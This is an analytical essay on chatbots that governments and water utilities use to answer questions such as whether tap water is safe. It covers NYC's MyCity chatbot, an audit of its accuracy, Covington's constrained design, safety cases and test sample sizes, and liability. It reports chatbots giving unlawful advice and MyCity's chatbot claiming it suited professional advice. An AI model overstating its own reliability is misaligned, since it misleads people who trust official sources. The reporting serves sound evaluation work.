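People who doubt a chatbot's answer about tap water can check it on their city's or water utility's website. When the chatbot is on that website, they have less reason to doubt the answer and no obvious place to check it. If a chatbot on the city's site, rather than an outside one like ChatGPT, gives a restaurant owner the wrong rule, then as far as the owner can tell, the answer came from the city.

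In an early trial of GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers from the British government's website, some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because they associated GOV.UK with credibility and a duty of care (*The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, 2024). Jevin West, a professor at the University of Washington, similarly said of New York's chatbot that people trust government differently, so officials should consider what happens to someone who follows bad advice (Offenhartz, *New York City’s AI chatbot*, 2024).

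ASU News' *Why some Arizona communities don’t drink tap water* (2026) reports that people who hear that their water is safe often keep buying bottled water. A false assurance from an official assistant would do them little harm and would mostly harm people who trust the city.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its chatbot as part of MyCity, a project to bring city services together on one website. Mayor Eric Adams announced the chatbot in October 2023, though the city's auditors date the launch to September. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to give business owners "trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages. The published errors don't concern water, but they show what can happen when an official assistant gets the authority's own rules wrong.

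In March 2024 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, and the local newsroom THE CITY revealed that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) lists some of its answers, which said that employers could take their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in New York, and the third is illegal except in rare circumstances. Days later, the chatbot told Offenhartz that a restaurant could still serve cheese that a rat had bitten, as long as it assessed the damage and informed the customers. The answer about tips is more dangerous because it sounds plausible, whereas most restaurant owners would recognise that the one about cheese is wrong.

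Adams kept the chatbot online. He admitted that it was "wrong in some areas" but argued that new technology improves when people use it and find problems. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called this "reckless and irresponsible." The public does ask questions that testers don't think of, but someone who is wrongly told that an illegal practice is allowed has no reason to report an error. The city could have collected real questions from the public and had its own staff check the chatbot's answers before the public saw them.

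The city strengthened the notice on the page. It now described the chatbot as a beta product, meaning an unfinished version on trial, and told visitors to double-check answers through the links and not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

### How accurate was it?

The city improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. In March 2025 it widened the range again by adding material from 311, the city's service for non-emergency questions and complaints, including reports of tap water problems.

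New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) examined how the chatbot was doing by then. In July and August 2025, people asked it more than 2,200 questions. Only 70 of them rated the answer, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The auditors put dissatisfaction at 71 percent, while the city put negative feedback at around 2.25 percent. Both figures seem to come from the same 50 complaints:

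50 ÷ 70 ≈ 71 percent

50 ÷ 2,200 ≈ 2.3 percent

The city's figure counts everyone who clicked nothing as satisfied. The auditors' figure covers only people who clicked, and annoyed people may be more likely to click. Neither figure measures accuracy, because a parent who wrongly hears that the water is safe might well give the answer a thumbs up.

The city also claimed that over 95 percent of the answers were accurate. The auditors found that it had divided by the number of questions recorded instead of the larger number asked. Using all the questions, they calculated a rate of between 84.8 and 92.7 percent for August 2025. The city's rate also left out answers it had labelled as having "room for improvement".

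The chatbot didn't answer 23 of 48 questions that the city thought it should have answered, including one about who the mayor was. When the auditors asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again in the same words. In another test, changing "kid 5 year old" to "5 year old kid" was enough to get a useful reply about summer camps. The auditors worried that this would disadvantage people who speak English as a second language.

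Because the answers vary, testers need to ask each question more than once. Suppose a chatbot wrongly calls a tap safe one time in five. A single try would miss the error 80 percent of the time, five tries about 33 percent (0.8⁵), and ten tries about 11 percent. Testers would also need to vary the spelling and word order.

### What the city checked before the launch

The auditors received a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The summary lacked the detail to show whether anyone had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers, or how often testing took place. City officials insisted that they did test the chatbot, including by deliberately trying to provoke errors, but the summary doesn't let anyone else judge how well. In March 2024, the month the errors became public, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, told a panel that the chatbot had "garnered trust" and that the government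 couldn't risk losing that trust "even one time".

The team behind GOV.UK Chat has been more open. It published the awkward finding about misplaced trust over two years before the launch. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) explains that experts and automated tools assess the answers, and that an answer counts as accurate only if it meets every standard for published government content. An answer with "room for improvement" would presumably fail that test. The inaccurate answers often covered only part of the question.

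Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced the official launch of the GOV.UK chatbot in May 2026. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group has since tested it and found it helpful for pointing people to information, but thought its accuracy might still be limited. The government also hopes the chatbot will reduce calls to its helplines. People may want to check doubtful answers with those helplines, so cutting them back would remove a safeguard.

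### The end of the MyCity chatbot

Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By February 4 the city had taken it down and posted a message that its "beta test has ended", according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The beta test had lasted more than two years, and officials had told the auditors they had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta.

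New York still uses AI to handle residents' questions. *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks* (Donnelly, 2026) describes a resident who typed "sewer backup" into the AI search in the city's 311 app after a foul smell filled an apartment building at midnight. The search failed to find the right answer. A new office was supposed to be evaluating the city's algorithms and handling complaints about them by June, but City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of it in July. In October the city proposed a rule that would require companies with chatbots to offer customers a person to talk to and to avoid repeatedly giving them incorrect information (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). Those would be reasonable minimum requirements for the city's own assistants as well.

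### The Arizona Water Chatbot

Researchers at Arizona State University, a public university, built a chatbot specifically about water. The Arizona Water Innovation Initiative's *Using the Arizona Water Chatbot* presents it as a way for the governor's office and other public agencies to inform residents about water management, conservation and drought. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, with sources that include rulings on tribal water rights, city plans, and material from the state's Department of Water Resources. Most of these sources concern how much water Arizona has and who may use it.

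Residents, however, often want to know about quality. Lauer, Storey and Ravichandran (2024), in *Arizona Water Survey Report*, collected 632 questions from a survey of 270 people, including "Is our water safe to drink?" (Arizona Water Innovation Initiative, 2025). Quality and safety was the largest of 13 categories, apparently with 151 questions, or 24 percent. Among people who had lived in the state for under two years, the share was 42 percent. The sample was young and 93 percent urban, so it is weak evidence about rural areas, where private wells are more common.

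Claire Lauer, one of the chatbot's two leaders, says in the Arizona Water Innovation Initiative's *2024 Year in Review* (2025) that residents can ask it how "we make it safe to drink". This question is about treatment, and the answer is the same for everyone on the same supply. A resident could read an accurate description of filters and chlorine and conclude that their own tap water is safe, but that also depends on the pipes in their house.

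Stephen Carradini, the other leader, says the team blocked harmful information, added "safety checks" and spent extra time preventing wrong answers. Residents took part in the testing. The review gives no error rate, so readers can't tell how well these measures worked.

### What the notice leaves the user with

The page where people use the chatbot is labeled "Free Research Preview". Arizona State University warns there that the chatbot may produce inaccurate information about "people, places, or facts", and that its answers are not the official policy positions of the university or its affiliates.

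The warning covers "people, places, or facts", which is nearly everything anyone could ask about, so it doesn't help users tell a doubtful answer from a reliable one. The part about policy positions makes sense for a disputed subject such as groundwater law, where a university wouldn't want a chatbot's answers taken as its own views, but whether someone's water contains lead is a question of fact. A resident who gets a "yes" to that question has an answer that nobody vouches for, from a tool the university promotes as a source of "reliable information". The experiments on disclaimers suggest that many people would act on the answer anyway.

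The chatbot links to its sources, which is helpful. For further information, its page lists the Department of Water Resources, the Arizona Water Association and the Arizona Municipal Water Users Association. It doesn't list the Department of Environmental Quality, the state agency that enforces drinking-water standards. Someone worried about their tap water could therefore follow the page's suggestions and end up asking an agency that manages water supply.

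GOV.UK Chat's notice is more useful because *About GOV.UK Chat* tells people to double-check and explains that the answers draw only on government guidance. A water chatbot's notice could also state what information the chatbot lacks: "This chatbot has no test results or current warnings for your address. Please ask your water supplier." The chatbot should also help people identify their supplier, since a renter whose landlord pays the water bill may not know the supplier's name. In the survey, 29 percent of renters' questions were about quality and safety, compared with 17 percent of homeowners'.

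### Covington's design

Covington Water District, a public utility south-east of Seattle that serves over 50,000 people, has built an assistant for its own staff. Its conference slides (2026) describe a design in which the language model does much less.

Suppose an employee asks whether water is available near a certain parcel of land. The model, GPT-4o, sorts the question into a category (intent classification) and fills in a fixed form with the category and the parcel number. Ordinary program code then builds the database query from the form, always in the same way. Here, the query checks whether the parcel is within 600 feet of the district's pipes. The model never writes the query because, according to the slides, a model can write one that looks right but returns the wrong records.

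For questions about fees and policies, the software retrieves passages from the district's documents and scores whether they are relevant and sufficient. The model writes an answer, with a citation, only after this scoring.

| Possible error | Does the design prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The model writes a faulty database query | Yes, because code builds the queries |
| The model changes a billing record | Yes, because its access is read-only |
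| The model answers a policy question from memory | Usually, if the scoring works |
| The question ends up in the wrong category | No |
| The record is wrong or out of date | No |
| The final answer misreports the record | Not reliably, but staff can check the source |

One of the district's sample answers contains an error of the kind in the last two rows. An employee asks for heavily used meters more than 20 years old. The assistant reports 14 meters "installed before 2003", but then gives January 2010 as the installation date of the meter it ranks first. The billing and map records both hold installation dates, so perhaps the code filtered by one and the answer gave the other. The slide could also be a mock-up. A mistake like this might send a field crew on one wasted trip, but it would matter much more in a list of homes whose lead results were supposedly below the action level.

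Another sample answer gives a water pressure of 61.5 pounds per square inch and cites a "live" source. The database connection is live, but the pressure is an estimate. If a nearby water main broke, the assistant would presumably still report 61.5, even though lost pressure is a common reason for a boil-water notice. The district hopes to add real-time pressure readings.

The slides report that lookups which used to take three to five minutes now take under ten seconds, but they include no test results on how often the answers are right. None of the assistant's four data sources contains water quality data, so it couldn't tell anyone whether the water is safe. This matters less while only employees use it, since they know what the records cover. But the district is considering a version for customers, some of whom will ask whether their water is safe, and the slides don't mention a fallback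 for that question.

The same design could work well for boil-water notices. The model would turn "is the water OK on Carla Court?" into a street name and a type of question, and code would search the utility's list. If code also put the result into a fixed sentence, the model could not invent a cancellation, as Grok may have done during the tsunami. The designers would still have to make sure that a search with no matches returns "no notice found" rather than "safe".

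### "Yes, it's safe"

Streebo's *Generative AI Agent for Utilities Water Customer Service*, an advertisement for a chatbot that utilities can buy, shows how an assistant can skip all of this. In it, a customer says the tap water looks cloudy today and asks whether it is safe. The chatbot replies "Yes, it's safe", says tiny air bubbles are the cause and adds that the water will clear in a few minutes. It then offers to send an alert if there is ever a "real" water quality issue in the area.

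This is marketing and not a record of advice to an actual customer. The explanation is also usually right, because air often turns tap water white and is harmless. But the chatbot has asked nothing, not even where the customer lives, and cloudy water can also be a sign of poor filtration. A careful operator would ask several questions first:

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What is your address? | The operator can check for notices, broken mains and repairs |
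| Does a glass of the water clear from the bottom up within a few minutes? | Air rises and escapes, while particles stay or sink |
| Does it have a colour or a smell? | Either one suggests something other than air |
| Has the pressure dropped, or did the water stop? | Lost pressure can let germs into the pipes |
| Is it every tap, or only the hot water? | If it is only the hot water, the cause may be the heater |
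| Will a baby or someone who is ill drink it? | The same risk may be too high for them |

The address should come first, because a boil-water notice may be in effect even if the water clears in a glass. Repairs to a main can let in the air that causes the bubbles and can also lead to a notice.

Even if only 3 in 1,000 reports of cloudy water (an invented figure) involved contamination, the risk would exceed the illustrative limit for calling the water "safe". Checking the address and asking about the glass would take a minute or two and could identify most callers who need more help.

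Complaints can also alert the utility to problems. If ten households on one street report cloudy water within an hour, a main may have broken without the utility knowing. An assistant that reassures each household but doesn't pass on the reports would keep that information from the people who could fix the pipe.

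## What should be shown before people rely on such answers

To decide whether an assistant is good enough for its website, a water utility needs more than ten correct answers in a demonstration or a one-page test summary like New York's. Engineers in other fields write a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anyone who disagrees can point to the step they think is wrong.

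Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram with the main claim at the top, the claims that support it below, and the evidence at the bottom. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. The paper applies the notation to the question of whether the most advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe. A safety case for a water assistant needs a more modest claim, which is much easier to test.

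### The main claim

Suppose the assistant serves one utility's customers and tells them whether they may drink their tap water. It can pass on the instruction from a notice in force. It can report that no notice covered the address at a stated time, and add that this doesn't rule out lead from the home's own pipes. Or it can hand the customer over to a person. The main claim could then be:

*When the utility knows that a customer should not drink the tap water as it is, the assistant tells the customer so or hands them over, with fewer than 1 exception in 1,000.*

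The words "the utility knows" exclude many hazards, including undiscovered contamination and lead in untested homes. A claim that covered those would be false from the first day. The safety case and the assistant both have to disclose this exclusion.

The next step is to look for ways the claim could fail, and a widely used method for this is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst starts from a loss, such as a customer falling ill, and works back to the hazard that could lead to it, in this case a customer wrongly believing that the water is fit to drink. The analyst then considers four ways each of the system's actions could be unsafe, and derives from each a constraint that the design must meet.

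| How the action is unsafe | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't happen | The assistant never mentions the notice | Software checks the list before every answer about drinking |
| It happens when it shouldn't | The assistant advises boiling during a do-not-drink advisory | The instruction comes from the notice, never from the model |
| It comes too early or too late | The assistant passes on an all-clear before the customer's street has one | Every all-clear names its notice and its streets |
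| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The assistant drops a notice because the feed went silent | A notice stands until an official source lifts it |

The method also covers the software and staff around the model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to tools that use language models for safety analysis. The hazards it found included a call to the model that nobody logged and two outputs that silently came from different model versions. Either fault would be serious for a utility, because staff investigating a customer's complaint about an answer need to know which model version produced it and which copy of the notice list it used.

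A hazard analysis should also list what the assistant doesn't know. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), a language model examines each command before a robot carries it out. It checks for four kinds of hazard at the level of the task, the surroundings and the user. It also lists missing information and marks whether each item is critical to the safety decision. For a water assistant, a missing street name is critical. The customer's age isn't critical if no one on the street should drink the water, but it may be if the utility has warned only parents of infants.

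Analysts can miss hazards, and people who want to launch a product may accept their own argument too easily. The reviewer should therefore have no stake in the launch, and preferably have the job of arguing against it.

### Six supporting claims

The main claim depends on six smaller ones, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant understands the question | Tests on real customer messages, including vague and misspelled ones |
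| It finds the right address | A check of every address in the billing records |
| Its data are current | Measured delays between the utility issuing a notice and the assistant using it |
| It applies the right rule | A table of instructions that a health official has checked and signed |
| Customers understand the wording | An experiment that records what customers would do |
| Someone notices when it fails | Deliberate faults, with a record of who noticed and how soon |

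Some of these can be checked in full, without sampling. A utility with 20,000 addresses can run all of them through the software and compare the results with its service map. The assistant should hand over any address it can't place. The rules take even less work to check, because three types of notice and five uses of water (drinking, cooking, brushing teeth, mixing formula and bathing) make only 15 instructions, which an official could check in an afternoon.

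Testers have to cause failures to find out whether the assistant detects them. They can disconnect the notice feed on a Saturday night, freeze it so that it keeps sending Friday's list, or delete one street from it. A disconnected feed is easy to detect, but a frozen one appears to work, so the software has to check the timestamp in the feed as well as the connection.

The share of customers who understand the wording will probably never reach 999 in 1,000. In the Oxford experiment, many people missed a relevant condition that the chatbot had mentioned. The main claim therefore covers what the assistant tells people, not what they do. The experiment on wording needs a separate standard, and a reasonable one is that customers must do at least as well with the assistant as with the utility's own notice.

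The case also has to cover answering and abstaining. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) builds a safety case for SimLingo, a driving system that can take instructions in words. That safety case has separate argument patterns for rejecting unsuitable instructions and for accepting suitable ones. A water assistant that handed over every customer would meet the main claim but be useless. The utility should therefore set a limit on how often the assistant hands over a customer whose question it could have answered.

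### How many unsafe cases a test needs

Suppose testers ask about *n* addresses where the water is unsafe, and the assistant gets every one right. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

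This approximation is called the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning behind it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events doesn't show the risk is zero. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the utility needs about 3,000 unsafe cases without a failure, or 2,995 by the exact formula.

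Common AI safety tests are too small to rule out rare harmful outputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful output once in 1,000 tries would have a 59 percent chance of giving none on AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 prompts. The largest set in the paper had 2,100 prompts, and a model that gives no harmful outputs on any of them has only been shown to have a rate below about 1 in 700.

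One failure doesn't have to end the test, but it makes the test longer:

| Failures allowed | Unsafe cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,750 |

The utility has to choose the row before it starts testing. If it adds cases after each failure until the results look good, the 95 percent figure no longer holds.

An assistant with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the claimed rate, still has a 26 percent chance of failing a test that requires 3,000 cases without an error. A developer who expects an occasional error may do better to plan for 6,300 cases and allow two errors.

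Testing the six claims separately would take more work. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, points out that the allowed chance of error must cover all the checks together. Splitting 5 percent equally among six checks leaves 0.83 percent for each, which raises the number of clean cases needed per check from 3,000 to about 4,800. If each of the six parts failed just under once in 1,000 cases, the whole system could still fail almost six times in 1,000. It is more efficient to run the 3,000 cases through the complete assistant, from the customer's message to the final answer, and use smaller tests of the parts to find out why something failed.

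The tolerable failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is a choice, which the same paper leaves to whoever owns the process. It doesn't recommend 2,995 as a universal sample size. On an ordinary day, a much worse assistant would satisfy the earlier rule for when to say "safe", because so few households are under a notice. But people don't ask at random, and after a main breaks, perhaps half of those asking live on affected streets. The chance of danger after a "no notice" answer is then almost the same as the assistant's failure rate, so the failure rate has to be below 1 in 500 to meet the illustrative limit for a healthy adult. For a newborn, it would have to be below 1 in 5,000, and the test would need 15,000 cases.

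### Constructed cases and what they leave out

A utility can't get 3,000 unsafe cases by waiting. If 1 question in 500 concerns unsafe water, it would need 1.5 million ordinary questions. At 100 questions a day, that would take 41 years. The testers therefore have to construct the cases, for example by taking 60 real notices from many utilities, adapting each to 10 local addresses and asking about each address in 5 ways:

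60 × 10 × 5 = 3,000

But these aren't 3,000 independent cases. If the assistant misreads one notice, it will probably get many of the 50 questions about that notice wrong. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* is how strongly results within a group resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With groups of 50 and a modest *r* of 0.1, the 3,000 cases are worth

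3,000 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 508

and a clean result shows a failure rate below about 1 in 170. If everything depends on whether the assistant reads the notice correctly, *r* is 1 and the test is worth only 60 cases. More notices help far more than more wordings, and EPA's records for 2021 alone contain thousands.

Constructed test cases also cover only the problems their writers thought of. A tester may write "Is there a boil notice on Carla Court?", while a customer writes "water brown again, ok for the dog and the kids?" Questions taken from the utility's phone and email records are more realistic, but people may write differently to a chatbot.

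The test also depends on a correct answer key. If the utility's records list a lead pipe as replaced but it is still in the ground, as prosecutors allege happened in Newark, an assistant that repeats the records will pass. The same problem arises when the utility issues a notice late. If software asks all the questions, the test also can't show whether a tired parent would notice the word "boil" in an answer.

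Safe addresses are easier to test because ordinary customer questions include plenty of them. Testing them shows how often the assistant raises a false alarm or hands over a customer needlessly. Testers should mix safe and unsafe addresses, since an assistant that warned everybody would pass a test with only unsafe ones.

### When to abstain and hand over

The utility should write down when the assistant must decline to answer, and ordinary code should apply the rule wherever possible. Covington's design, in which code builds the database queries, shows how to keep such decisions away from the language model. Sensible triggers include an address the software can't locate, a notice list past its expiry limit, two official sources that conflict, and any mention of illness or a strange taste, smell or colour.

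An assistant that declines to answer should give customers a phone number that someone will answer and advice on what to drink until they get through, rather than only saying "Please contact your utility." Bottled water is the safest suggestion because it suits all three kinds of notice. When the assistant transfers customers, it should pass on their address and the conversation so that they don't have to start again.

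Staff can also take only a limited number of handed-over calls, and a serious emergency can exceed that limit. In a hypothetical case, 5,000 customers ask the assistant for help in the first three hours after a large main breaks, and it hands over a fifth of them. Ten employees who each take 12 calls an hour can handle 360 of those 1,000 calls, so the other 640 customers wait or give up. During a known emergency, the assistant should therefore give the official instruction to everyone who might be affected and hand over only customers who say they have already drunk the water or can't get any other.

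### Monitoring, retesting and drills

After launch, ordinary traffic gives little information about dangerous errors. With 100 questions a day, about 73 a year would concern unsafe water. Even if someone checked all 73 answers and found no failures, that would show only that the failure rate on such questions is below about 4 percent.

A better method is to review earlier answers after every notice, which would catch errors that no customer reports. Software can list everyone who asked about an affected address since the problem may have begun and was told there was no notice. The utility can then warn those who left a phone number and count how many people it told too late.

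An incident should mean any answer that failed to warn a customer whose address was under a notice, even if nobody drank the water. After one confirmed incident, the utility should switch the assistant to referrals until staff find the cause. Each report should record the question, the answer, the model version, the time of the data and, if known, what the customer did. Publishing these reports would also help other utilities, many of which probably buy their assistants from the same few suppliers.

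The utility must repeat the test after every change to the model, the instructions given to it, the notice feed or the address software. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, OMB, treats a change as significant if it makes earlier evaluations misleading. Replacing the underlying model is such a change, so the contract should require the supplier to give notice beforehand and let the utility keep the old version until the new one has passed the test.

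Frequent retesting has a statistical cost. A version that fails exactly once in 1,000 cases has a 5 percent chance of passing the 3,000-case test by luck. If a supplier sends 12 such versions in a year, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 percent

Test cases also become less useful with reuse. If developers fix each failure and rerun the same cases, the assistant will eventually do very well on those cases, but not necessarily on other questions. OMB advises agencies to make sure that vendors don't train their systems on the test data. The utility should keep some cases secret and replace them regularly.

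Drills test the people as well as the software. The utility could issue a simulated notice for a street that exists only in its test records, while an employee repeatedly asks the assistant about an address there. The test street needs an unmistakable label so that the simulated notice can't reach real customers. The drill measures how long the warning takes to appear, whether it gives the right instruction and how soon it ends after the all-clear. Later drills can copy real difficulties, such as Mountain View's partly lifted notice or Kauai's corrected statement. Four drills a year are too few to establish a failure rate, but they could easily reveal that nobody updates the list at weekends.

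### Should an assistant give a yes or no?

Some people would argue that all this effort is unnecessary because an assistant should never tell anyone whether the water is fit to drink and should always refer customers to the utility. The utility has the facts, and a phone call usually takes a few minutes. People tend to remember the "yes" and forget the conditions. A simple ban is also easy to check, whereas a safety case can run to hundreds of pages that few outsiders will read. The 115 British health organisations make a milder version of this argument when they ask for referrals on high-risk topics.

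Others compare the assistant with what people would do without it. Someone referred to the office at 11pm may find it closed and instead ask a neighbour, try a general chatbot that has no information about their street, or drink the water. Phone staff make mistakes too, and some customers don't speak their language. Wu and colleagues calculated that recommending nothing could do more severe harm than any model they tested, which suggests that refusals can do more harm than wrong answers, although the harm is harder to see. OMB's memorandum similarly requires agencies to assess the possible impacts of "using or not using AI" and to compare the AI with existing processes.

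The two sides are closer than they appear. The cautious side should accept direct warnings, because it would be absurd to withhold an official warning just to avoid saying "no". The other side can't defend a bare "yes, it's safe", because no assistant has checked for every danger that "safe" rules out. They still disagree about whether an assistant that finds no notice for a customer should say so and explain the limits of that finding, or only refer the customer elsewhere.

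It is hard to choose between answering directly and giving only a referral. Suppose that 30 percent of people who get only a referral never follow it up, while a direct answer warns almost everyone under a notice and about 5 percent of them ignore the warning. More people under a notice would then heed it if the assistant answered directly. But customers who are told there is no notice may be less likely to call the utility, where an employee might have suggested a lead test.

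| Of 1,000 households | Referral only | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Under a boil-water notice, drink unboiled water | 300 | 50 |
| High lead and no notice, never get a test | 900 | 980 |

A direct answer is far better than a referral for households under a boil-water notice, but worse for those with high lead in their water. In a town with new pipes, the direct answer is clearly better overall. In an old town with 20 households under a notice and 200 with high lead, it would keep five households from drinking unboiled water that day but leave 16 more drinking water with high lead, possibly for years. The referral might well be better there.

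A randomised experiment could replace these guesses. Researchers would give customers a realistic situation and assign them to receive a direct answer, a referral, or the utility's existing website and phone line. They would record what customers choose to drink, whether they follow the referral, and whether they ask for a lead test. Some customers should take part at night, and some in a language other than English. A few hundred people per group would be enough to detect differences as large as those in the table. Testers could also phone the utility's staff with the constructed cases, because the safety of a referral depends on the answers staff give.

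The assistant should refer people instead of answering if nearly everyone follows referrals and "no notice" discourages many lead tests. If many people ignore referrals, and a sentence about lead in its answer prompts as many tests as a phone call would, it should answer. Results may differ between utilities. Until someone does the experiment, it seems a reasonable compromise for the assistant to pass on warnings directly and follow every "no notice" with an offer to arrange a lead test.

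### The EU's AI Act

No law that applies at the end of 2026 appears to require a utility to show any of this before it launches a water chatbot.

The AI Act has its strictest duties for "high-risk" uses, which include AI that works as a safety component in the supply of water. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this as AI that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and they exclude systems that are "merely supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented". The operator must also be one that its government has designated as critical. An AI pressure sensor in such a utility's pipes is high-risk, but a chatbot that tells the same utility's customers whether low pressure means they should boil their water apparently would not be, because it is informational, even though a wrong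 answer could make people ill.

The guidelines were still drafts in late July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, and their examples don't include a chatbot of this kind. A utility would therefore have to apply the general wording itself.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply even to the pressure sensor. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 kept August 2 as the start date for the transparency rules, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, but postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses to December 2, 2027. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and that those that public authorities use have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

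The transparency rules do cover a water assistant, so its provider must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the amendment did not defer this duty for systems that interact directly with people. A chatbot can meet the duty with a single line of text even if its answers rely on last week's notice list.

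### US federal agencies

OMB's memorandum comes much closer to a safety case. For "high-impact" AI, an agency must test the system before launch in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If it can't see the vendor's code, it must test the system another way, such as by querying the service and observing the answers. It must also assess whether the data suit the purpose, get a review from someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system, and have a named official sign to accept the risk. After launch, it must watch for changes in the system, its data and its use. The AI needs a fail-safe where practicable, and the public must be able to give feedback where appropriate.

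Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the AI. According to FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*, EPA and other agencies met the deadline, some reclassified their systems, and a few appeared to have missed it.

Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on, among other things, human health and safety. An EPA assistant that told people whether to drink their water would seem to qualify. But parts of the memorandum refer to *agency* decisions, and here the resident decides, so an agency could argue that its chatbot only provides information. The memorandum weakens that argument by counting risks from AI that "merely informs" a decision, though this passage describes risk in general and doesn't change the definition of high-impact AI.

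Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. New York's "beta test" would have been hard to fit into that exemption, because it ran on a public website for more than two years. The rules didn't apply to New York, though, because they bind only federal agencies and not the cities, states, private companies and local utilities most likely to run a water assistant.

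### Liability for a wrong answer

People can still go to court after something goes wrong. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided on February 14, 2024. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot suggested that he could claim the lower bereavement fare after travelling. The chatbot linked to a page with the correct rule, which was that he could not. The tribunal held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (DWW, *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*). It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

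Air Canada had argued, in the tribunal's words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". The law firm Lerners lists the five things that make up negligent misrepresentation, and a customer who fell ill after a false reassurance could use the same list:

| What Moffatt had to show | For a water customer |
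|---|---|
| The company owed a duty of care | Probably easy against the customer's own utility |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | Easy for "it's safe", harder for "no notice found at 9.15am" |
| The company was negligent | Depends on how it tested and monitored the assistant |
| The person relied on the statement | Needs a record of the conversation |
| The reliance caused a loss | Hard, because stomach illness has many causes and harm from lead appears slowly |

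A link to the utility's notice page might not protect the utility from liability, since a link didn't protect Air Canada. A good safety case would be evidence that the utility took reasonable care, while a test report showing failures that nobody fixed would be evidence against it.

*Moffatt* has limited authority. In a message to colleagues titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the law scholar Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially, but expected many similar cases. A city-owned utility in the United States may also be partly immune from negligence claims, depending on the state. Because the claim requires a false statement, this kind of liability gives companies a reason to refuse questions even when refusing does more harm than answering.

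On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot had given its two directors specialist titles they didn't hold. The court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, according to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*. MME (2026) reports that the court ordered the clinic not to repeat the claims, even though it had already shut the chatbot down.

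The Munich court that ruled against Google's AI Overviews two weeks later reasoned that Google is directly liable for them because it composes new statements from its sources. A search engine that only lists links usually becomes liable only after someone has told it about a clear violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) adds that the court held the AI Act inapplicable on the facts. Google has appealed. In June, a Berlin court ruling in a different context treated the summaries as another form of search result, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. These cases concerned reputations and misleading advertising, so they don't settle what a company owes someone who drank unsafe water because of a wrong answer.

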